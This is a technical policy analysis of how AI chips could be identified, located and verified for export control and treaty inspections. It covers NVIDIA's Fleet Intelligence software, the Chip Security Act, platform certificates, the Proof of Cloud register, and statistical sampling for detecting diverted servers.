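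Sales records are the weakest records for tracing a chip to its user. A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner), explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each company may know only its own supplier and customer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older method, in which employees watched a production run and followed the sealed crates to their destination, but this was expensive and open to abuse. American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. These trackers follow shipments rather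 than individual chips, and stop being useful once somebody finds them or unpacks the goods.

### What a query reveals to the manufacturer

A revocation query to NVIDIA identifies the certificate and shows NVIDIA when and from what network address the query was sent. One query reveals little, but ten thousand a day from the same address would show roughly how many GPUs a data center has, where it connects to the internet and when some of the chips stop appearing in queries. A request for an AMD certificate also includes the processor's firmware versions, so AMD can tell which machines have outdated firmware.

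A treaty inspector's queries also reveal which chips will be checked. If inspectors looked up 59 certificates before visiting a site, someone with access to the manufacturer's logs could tell the owner which 59 chips to have ready. The inspectors could avoid this by looking up the certificates after the visit, or by looking up the certificate of every chip at the site.

A downloadable list, like AMD's for its EPYC processors, avoids the problem altogether. Intel offers software that lets a data center keep local copies of certificates. If NVIDIA published a signed list of revoked certificates each day, and 10,000 out of ten million had been revoked, the list would take up less than a megabyte.

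### NVIDIA's fleet software

In December 2025, NVIDIA described the service that became Fleet Intelligence as optional software that customers install to monitor the health of their GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, NVIDIA itself made the software compulsory for non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) describes the software as a way to verify the identity and location of NVIDIA products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the U.S. Department of Commerce that administers export controls.

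On each server, an agent program sends NVIDIA information about the machine and its GPUs. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the information includes signed evidence, which NVIDIA's attestation service checks before returning a pass or fail. NVIDIA can also estimate a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and NVIDIA's servers.

These results are not equally reliable. The owner cannot forge the signed evidence without a key, and NVIDIA's server apparently supplies the nonce, since the agent stores an address for nonces when it enrolls. The delay estimate is about as accurate as looking up a location by internet address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites Reuters. It may suggest a country but not a building.

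The rest is information that the owner could falsify. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, each server starts with no assigned location, and the customer puts it in a "compute zone", which might be a data center, a state or a country. A location of "Malaysia" in the downloadable inventory spreadsheet is therefore only the customer's claim. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but a dishonest customer could modify that code to report false serial numbers.

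The software is weakest for older chips. It monitors H100s but does not attest them, so a list of a neocloud's H100s would depend on unsigned reports. According to *Usage*, NVIDIA's manual for the agent, the installation check also accepts Ampere GPUs, including the A100, but GPUs of that generation cannot attest at all.

An administrator can stop a server's reports with a single command, and NVIDIA recommends doing so when retiring a machine. If a server stops reporting, someone therefore has to find out whether it has been scrapped, is broken or is in another country. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, and the customer can change that period. The rack in Shanghai was discovered about a year after it shipped, so in a similar case the useful records might have just expired.

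Coverage is also limited. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) puts it at more than 100,000 GPUs, while Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Few of the smuggled chips would have belonged to customers willing to install monitoring software. NVIDIA would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

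CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compared five kinds of location check and concluded that only physical inspections and timed signals to trusted servers were good enough at the time. It found that inventory tools fell short on security. For timed checks, it recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA has such a conflict because it sells chips to the companies it monitors. NVIDIA's software could still produce useful leads, but a regulator should ask for the signed evidence and check it independently instead of accepting NVIDIA's "pass".

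### Duties under American law

American export rules require a license to send advanced AI chips to many destinations. Exporters must keep transaction records for five years and produce them if the government asks, and an individual license can impose further conditions. Exporters do not appear to have a general duty to file the serial numbers of the chips they export. Martin reports that NVIDIA also plans to apply new Commerce Department rules on GPU servers, but these cover who uses the servers remotely.

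The Chip Security Act would add a requirement to check where exported chips are. The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for covered chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July revision, offered several alternatives: audits or inventories at the buyer's site, certifications by American companies that all their chips are accounted for, timed signals to a trusted server, or other methods the department might choose.

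The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department a year to require a mechanism that shows whether a chip has been diverted, using techniques already feasible when the act becomes law. In November 2026, Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defense act, and Rehman expected the final text in December. The bill therefore imposed no duties as of early December.

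Even if it passed, the bill as the committee approved it would not necessarily create a register. A company could presumably comply with timed signals or certifications without giving the government a serial number. An inventory would be hard to check without identifiers, but the quoted text does not specify which ones to record. The staffing estimate doesn't suggest a register either. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, for work that includes writing regulations, processing licenses, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress.

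Another provision may matter more for identifiers. Companies involved in making, selling or transferring advanced AI chips would have to give the department information on request, even if they don't need a license, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The office expects them to have that information readily available. The provision could give at least the American government access to the test, build and sales records of companies along the supply chain.

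Rehman mainly objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so owners could prepare for them. That is a weakness, but the alleged dummy servers suggest that surprise audits would not be enough if inspectors only read labels.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, objected in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. Its decision in November 2026 to require location checks of neoclouds supports Foster's account.

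### When the operator is also the issuer

Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and mostly rent out computing time on them rather than sell them. The same company therefore assigns the serial numbers, holds the test results, signs any certificates, runs the machines and answers the inspector. No customer would have an invoice for 5,000 TPUs that Google left out of a declaration, and no buyer would notice if it issued extra certificates.

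The best outside evidence would come from suppliers, because both companies depend on other firms to make and package their chips. If a foundry delivered 1,000 wafers and each yielded between 50 and 60 working dies, the operator should have 50,000 to 60,000 accelerators. An omission of 5,000 could go undetected within that range, but test records for individual dies would narrow it. Memory deliveries provide another check. If each accelerator uses eight stacks and the memory companies delivered 440,000 stacks, the operator could have built at most 55,000 accelerators.

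Somebody outside the company also needs to have recorded an identifier for each chip. A packaging contractor could give the register each die ID before delivering the chips, or an inspector could enroll each accelerator's public key, if it has one, when the accelerator arrives at the data center. The inspector could then compare keys with a separate record, so it would matter much less that the operator signed the original certificate.

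The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act would accept certifications from an American company that keeps continuous and secure control of its chips. That may be reasonable for American export enforcement, since the government can punish Google or Amazon for a false statement. A foreign treaty partner would get much less assurance, because it would be relying on the word of the inspected company and its government.

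### The Pentium III serial number

An identifier can fail because people object to who might read it. In January 1999, Intel announced that its Pentium III processors would each have a 96-bit serial number, which it promoted as a way to identify computers in online shopping and help companies track their machines. Any program could read the number with a processor instruction, so privacy groups feared that websites would use it to track people online, and they called for a boycott.

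Intel quickly agreed to turn the number off by default. The German computer magazine *c't* then reported that software could turn it back on without the user's knowledge. Intel left the number out of the Pentium 4.

This problem is milder for accelerators in data centers. An H100 in a rack usually belongs to a company and may serve thousands of people, so someone who reads its serial number learns little about any of them. Companies and governments now worry more about what a foreign manufacturer could learn about their hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports NVIDIA's concern that it could lose overseas customers' trust because of chip tracking.

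The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location checks would collect far less data than companies already collect, such as each GPU's power use and temperature, and would not reveal what the chips compute. This is a good answer to the claim that the checks are spyware, but it does not settle who may use the data later. Fleet Intelligence went from optional health monitoring to a compulsory tool against smuggling in less than a year, the kind of change that opponents of the Pentium III serial number feared.

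### Secrecy and inspection

Some commercial objections have substance. Serial numbers can reveal how many products a company makes, as Allied statisticians showed in the Second World War when they estimated German tank production from captured tanks. If the numbers run in sequence from 1 and the highest of $k$ randomly sampled numbers is $m$, a good estimate of the total is

$$\hat N = m\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)-1.$$

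If the highest running count among 20 accelerators from one production week were 9,500, a competitor would estimate that week's output at 9,974. Random IDs would prevent this, but manufacturers cannot change the numbers on chips they have already made.

For governments, the locations are more sensitive than the numbers. A complete register could show an adversary which data centers to attack and how much computing power the armed forces have. A country might therefore refuse to declare military sites, which would leave a gap large enough to defeat the agreement.

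One partial solution is to declare each chip in a sealed form. The owner combines the identifier with a long random number $r$, gives the register only the hash

$$c=H(\text{identifier}, r),$$

and reveals the identifier and $r$ if an inspector selects that entry. The owner can't substitute another identifier afterward, because it would produce a different hash. The random number is essential. There are only ten trillion possible 13-digit serial numbers, and a single gaming GPU could hash them all in less than an hour.

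An inspector who sampled 59 entries would then learn 59 identifiers instead of 10,000. The number of hashes would still reveal the number of chips, but the parties to an agreement that limits computing power have to disclose that anyway. Detecting duplicates is a harder problem, because if two owners declared the same chip with different random numbers, the hashes would not match. A neutral body could solve this by hashing every identifier with a single secret key, but it would have to see the identifiers or be able to test guesses, and both countries would have to trust it with the key.

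Identifiers also cannot show how a chip is used, whatever inspectors are allowed to see. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as separate things to verify. An owner who does not want to hand over customer names or workloads can therefore fairly object to some kinds of inspection, but not to providing a list of serial numbers and public keys.

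Inspectors need less information from the owner if they can get reference records elsewhere. A manufacturer could give a treaty body a signed list of the identifiers it issued, without customer names. The body could then look up chips during inspections without involving the manufacturer or telling it which chips were checked, and the owner would not have to reveal its suppliers. The manufacturer would have to disclose its production totals, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, and other countries would still have to trust it not to leave chips off the list.

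## Tying the identifiers of one server together

Suppose manufacturers give a treaty body complete lists of the identifiers they have issued. An inspector could then confirm that a chassis number, a board serial number, a die ID and a device certificate are all genuine, but would still not know whether they belong to the same machine. An owner could show the inspector the chassis of one server and collect signed responses from the GPUs in another, and every identifier would be on the lists.

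NVIDIA publishes nothing that connects these identifiers, and the problem extends beyond NVIDIA. The IETF's *Intel profile* (2025), a draft internet standard, describes machines in which several parts each produce signed evidence and software bundles it. According to the draft, the bundle represents only part of how the machine is put together.

### Build records and platform certificates

The missing links exist in factory records, but for an eight-GPU server they are probably split between two companies. NVIDIA or its contractor can record which eight modules went onto a baseboard, and the server maker can record which baseboard went into which chassis. Both records would include the baseboard's serial number, so a register could join them by matching that number. For 2,000 servers, the joined record would connect each chassis to its eight modules, 16,000 in total, and the modules to their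 dies and keys.

A company can edit its own database, so a treaty body would want a copy that the company signed when the server shipped. The Trusted Computing Group has a standard format for this, the platform certificate, which lists the manufacturer and model of each component in a server and is signed by the server maker. It also identifies the server's TPM certificate, so a verifier who gets a signed answer from the TPM knows which parts list to consult. Dell and HPE offer these certificates so that customers can check whether anyone changed the parts during shipping.

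The format can include a reference to a component's own certificate. A server maker could therefore list each H100's device certificate beside its board serial number, which would supply the missing link. But component serial numbers are optional, so a treaty body would have to specify what the list must contain.

The signature protects the parts list but not the readings an inspector compares with it, because the owner can make the server's software report the identifiers on the list. If the owner moves a plug-in TPM to another machine, the link to the parts list moves with it.

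Intel already signs a record that links parts of a server, but it covers only processors. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, explains that each processor has a permanent ID and that the server generates a resettable ID when it first starts. The signed record, called a manifest, shows which processors belong to which server ID.

The server's owner, or someone acting for the owner, can then sign a statement that this server ID belongs to a named company. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a format for this statement. Intel's software makes the statement valid for five years by default, and the format has no way to revoke an individual statement. Bronk and colleagues recommend resetting the server when it changes hands, which gives it a new ID and makes the old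 statement useless.

That works for an honest seller. An owner who wanted to hide a sale would not reset the server, and Flashbots acknowledges that a server removed without a reset would keep passing until the statement expired or somebody updated the records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's short paper of the same title, *Mind the Gap*, describes all such proofs as snapshots that depend on the provider's inventory.

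### Repairs and unrecorded swaps

Even an accurate build record soon goes out of date. If 5% of the 16,000 modules at a site fail each year, technicians will replace 800, or about 15 a week. The Trusted Computing Group's format allows for this with "delta" certificates, which list the parts added, removed or modified. The server maker can sign the update if its own technician did the repair, but if the owner's staff did it, an update signed by the owner is little better evidence than the owner's word.

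A register can at least prevent backdating. Each update can include a hash of the previous one,

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\ \text{change}_t,\ \text{date}_t),$$

and the owner sends $h_t$ to the register on the day of the repair. An owner whom an inspector catches with the wrong module in October then can't produce a repair record from August, because the register would already have a different hash for that month.

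The table shows how an unrecorded swap might look, with made-up identifiers.

| Field | Recorded in January | Read in October |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis serial number | C-1047 | C-1047 |
| Baseboard serial number | B-2210 | B-2210 |
| Module 5: board serial number | M-0385 | M-7716 |
| Module 5: PDI | P-61A4 | P-E90C |
| Module 5: public key | K-3F52 | K-B817 |
| Other seven modules | 21 values | The same 21 values |

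The full record shows that somebody has replaced a whole module, which a register of chassis numbers alone would not show. It doesn't show why the module was replaced. The inspector has to find out where M-0385 went and where M-7716 came from.

If M-0385 is in another server at the same site, technicians probably swapped two modules while looking for a fault. If NVIDIA has a record of its return under warranty, the repair was genuine and the owner only failed to report it. If nobody can find M-0385, the owner may have sold it. The new module should have been in the register already, as a declared spare or a new purchase. If another owner has declared the new module, one of the two entries is wrong.

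The deadline for reporting repairs also matters. With 800 replacements a year and a 30-day deadline, about 66 modules at the site would have out-of-date records at any moment, and the owner could claim that 66 missing modules were out for repair. A seven-day deadline would cut this to about 15. The owner should also have to either keep each failed module until an inspector has seen it or return it to the manufacturer and have the manufacturer confirm receipt.

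### The Proof of Cloud register

The Proof of Cloud alliance, a group made up mostly of blockchain companies, already runs a small public register that connects processors to buildings. The register is for customers who worry that somebody with physical access has copied a server's keys. The alliance's *Proof of Cloud Website* describes it as a "signed registry" of the hardware identities of cloud servers. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, members include Secret Network, Phala Network, Oasis and Flashbots.

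According to zkVerify (2025), another member, each entry matches a processor's hardware ID to the facility that houses it, and several members check and sign the entry. In the first enrollment ceremony, members sent random challenges to five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, verified the signed reports as they arrived and compared hashes of the results. These steps show that genuine processors answered, but someone still has to vouch for which facility houses them.

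The Proof of Cloud Alliance's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* describes how a lookup works:

1. A user submits a signed report from a processor.
2. The alliance's server verifies the report and extracts the hardware ID, which is the chip ID on AMD processors and the Platform Provisioning ID on Intel's.
3. It checks the ID against a list of approved machines and a list of revoked ones. A machine on both lists counts as revoked.
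4. If the machine passes, the server issues a signed token with the machine's ID, a label, the time and a hash of the report.

The user still has to check that the report contains the nonce they sent. The alliance's server has no record of which nonce that was, so it could issue a token for an old report.

The register depends on human witnesses. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the alliance planned two stronger levels, one with cryptographic links to a TPM and one with continuous monitoring, but had deployed neither. The public log promised in the alliance's charter also had no search interface. According to the same paper, it is doubtful that checking processors one at a time can scale, since enrolling 2,000 servers at five machines per ceremony would take 400 ceremonies.

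In 2026 a user of confidential computing software complained in an online discussion that at least one listed machine was in a garage. The user cited a Phala video in which, by the user's account, a participant was surprised to learn that his garage-hosted hardware was on the list. The user guessed that the alliance had trusted him because he was a long-standing provider. The user raised the problem in the alliance's code repository and had received no reply a week later. Another critic pointed to a conflict of interest, because companies that maintain the list also sell services that depend on it.

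The garage story is secondhand, and nobody in the discussion confirmed it. If it is true, the failure is serious, because the owner of a listed machine in a garage could open it, copy the processor's key and use any other computer to answer under the listed ID. For each server, a treaty register would need location evidence that outsiders could review, such as the names of the witnesses, the date of the visit and the server's position in the building.

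Google runs a similar lookup for its own servers, described in *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. Anyone with a signed report from one of Google's Intel-based confidential virtual machines can look up the processor's ID in a public registry. The record gives the host's location and the date when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. The location in the sample record is a region, "us-central1", rather than a building. Flashbots has added this check to its verification software because it is available now, but would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt. The registry would not give an inspector visiting Google independent evidence for the company's declaration, because Google also supplies the registry's records.

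Both registers identify processors. If an owner removed all eight H100s from a listed server, its entry would remain correct.

### Linking a processor to a TPM

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a cryptographic method intended to show that a processor's report and a TPM's report come from the same chassis. The aim is to stop an attacker from running a confidential virtual machine on a server at home while forwarding its TPM requests to a reputable data center. Despite the paper's title, the method is separate from the Proof of Cloud alliance's register of human-witnessed machines.

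They built a prototype on Google Cloud, using a rented Intel server with a physical TPM. The physical TPM belongs to the server, and a simulated TPM serves the virtual machine. The method links them in four steps:

1. As the server starts, it records hashes of its main software in the physical TPM. This software includes the program that simulates a TPM.
2. The simulated TPM creates a signing key that works only while the physical TPM holds the expected hashes. The physical TPM signs a hash of the new public key.
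3. The virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key into its own report, which the processor's attestation system signs.
4. The verifier sends a nonce for both reports, checks the signatures, and compares the key hashes and the software measurements. It then follows the physical TPM's certificate back to the cloud company.

So the processor's report points to the simulated TPM's key, which points to a physical TPM that the cloud company has certified. Rezabek and colleagues prove, in a formal model, that the method works against an attacker who controls all the host's software but cannot tamper with the hardware.

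Rezabek and colleagues also timed each part of the check over 500 runs. A signed report took about 0.55 seconds from the physical TPM and 0.3 seconds from the simulated one. The processor's attestation took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on a local server, and comparing measurements took about 0.2 seconds. They put the total at about 0.6 seconds. Even with the slowest figures and the steps run one after another, a check would take less than two seconds, so an inspector could check 2,000 servers in about an hour.

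Matching measurements can't identify a machine because, as Rezabek and colleagues point out, two servers with the same firmware and software produce the same hashes. A data center may have thousands of identical servers, so the processor's hardware ID and the TPM's certificate have to distinguish them. A register could strengthen the method by recording which processor and TPM an inspector found together, and rejecting any other combination.

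The greater difficulty is that the verifier must trust several companies. Intel and the TPM's manufacturer have to protect their keys. The cloud company has to issue certificates only for TPMs in its own data centers, keep attackers away from the hardware, and not tamper with the hardware itself. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain from an attack. That argument may satisfy a customer who rents a server from Google, but an inspector checking Google would have to trust Google.

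They suggest that another authority could certify servers outside the cloud, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusions. A treaty body could do this, but its inspectors would have to seal every chassis and return after every repair. The method also doesn't yet work with AMD's processors, which lack the registers needed to measure software while it runs. Nor does it cover GPUs, so a GPU in another building could still supply the server's attestation reports, as in TEE.fail, which used borrowed reports.

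### One inspection of 2,000 servers

Until someone provides a signed link between all the parts, an inspector has to establish the connection by examining machines. Suppose that an owner has declared 2,000 eight-GPU servers and that $R$ of them are replicas. The inspector selects $n$ different servers at random. The probability that the sample includes at least one replica is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{2000-R}{n}}{\binom{2000}{n}}.$$

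With 200 replicas, a random sample of 30 servers has about a 96% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the inspector needs to sample 277 servers if there are 20 replicas, and 1,900 if there is only one. Random sampling is therefore much better at detecting large diversions than small ones.

If a full check takes an hour and four teams each work eight hours a day, they can check 30 servers in one day but need nine days for 277. Nine days gives the owner time to react, so inspectors should draw a new part of the sample each morning.

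An owner who has sold 200 modules is less likely to be caught if they took all the modules from 25 servers than if they took one from each of 200. If the inspector checks every module in 30 servers, the chance of selecting at least one affected server is about 32% with 25 emptied servers and 96% with 200 servers missing one module each.

The inspector must also prevent the owner from substituting genuine servers for the selected ones. If the owner learns the 30 chassis numbers in advance, staff can move those labels to 30 genuine servers. The register should therefore include each server's rack and position, and the inspector should go straight to the selected positions. After each check, the inspector should put a seal on the chassis so that the same hardware can't appear under another number.

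Sampling a replica helps only if the check can expose it. Reading labels alone would not expose a replica with a perfect label, however large the sample.

The next table shows the chance of detecting 200 substitutes with a sample of 30. Each column adds a check to those on its left. All the substitutes have perfect labels, and each check always works on the kinds of substitute it can expose.

| What replaced the 200 servers | Labels | Power on and run a calculation | Compare readings | Send a challenge | Disconnect the network |
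|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty replicas | 0% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Cheaper GPUs with false readings | 0% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Other H100s with true readings | 0% | 0% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Other H100s with false readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| Servers that forward everything to the sold ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Other H100s with copied keys and false readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

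Powering on a server and running a calculation on it exposes empty replicas and cheaper GPUs, but doesn't reveal whether the owner has brought in real H100s from another site for the week.

Comparing readings exposes those H100s if the owner has changed only the labels on the chassis. The board serial numbers and PDIs won't match the record for that chassis, and a search of the register may show which site they came from. This check requires a record that links each server's identifiers, because the borrowed modules would all appear on a simple list of every serial number at every site. An owner who falsified the software consistently could still make the readings match.

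An inspector can detect false readings by sending each H100 a nonce chosen on site and checking that the key that signed the response matches the key on file for that position in that chassis. The borrowed H100s would fail this check because they don't have the declared chips' keys. An H100 may have to restart in confidential computing mode to respond, so sampling 30 servers could interrupt 1.5% of the site, and sampling 277 could interrupt 14%.

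Even with an inspector standing beside it, a server can borrow a sold chip's answer by forwarding the nonce and the test calculation to that chip. But the inspector can disconnect the network cables before sending the nonce through a local connection. The answer then has to come from inside the chassis unless the owner has hidden another link, such as a radio. If something still seems wrong, the inspector can move a module to a trusted baseboard and repeat the challenge there.

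A substitute accelerator with a copied key would pass every check in the table, although nobody appears to have published a way to copy an H100's key. A timing fingerprint taken before the sale might expose the substitute. For A100s and other accelerators without attestation, the inspector would have to read the identifiers on trusted hardware instead of issuing the challenge.

Some mismatches will be innocent. With a 30-day deadline for reporting repairs, about 66 of the site's 16,000 modules would have outdated records. A sample of 30 servers (240 modules) would include one such mismatch on average, and a sample of 277 servers would include about nine. The inspector should therefore treat a single unexpected module as a reason to ask for the repair record and the old part. A repair backlog is unlikely to explain a server in which all eight modules are unexpected.
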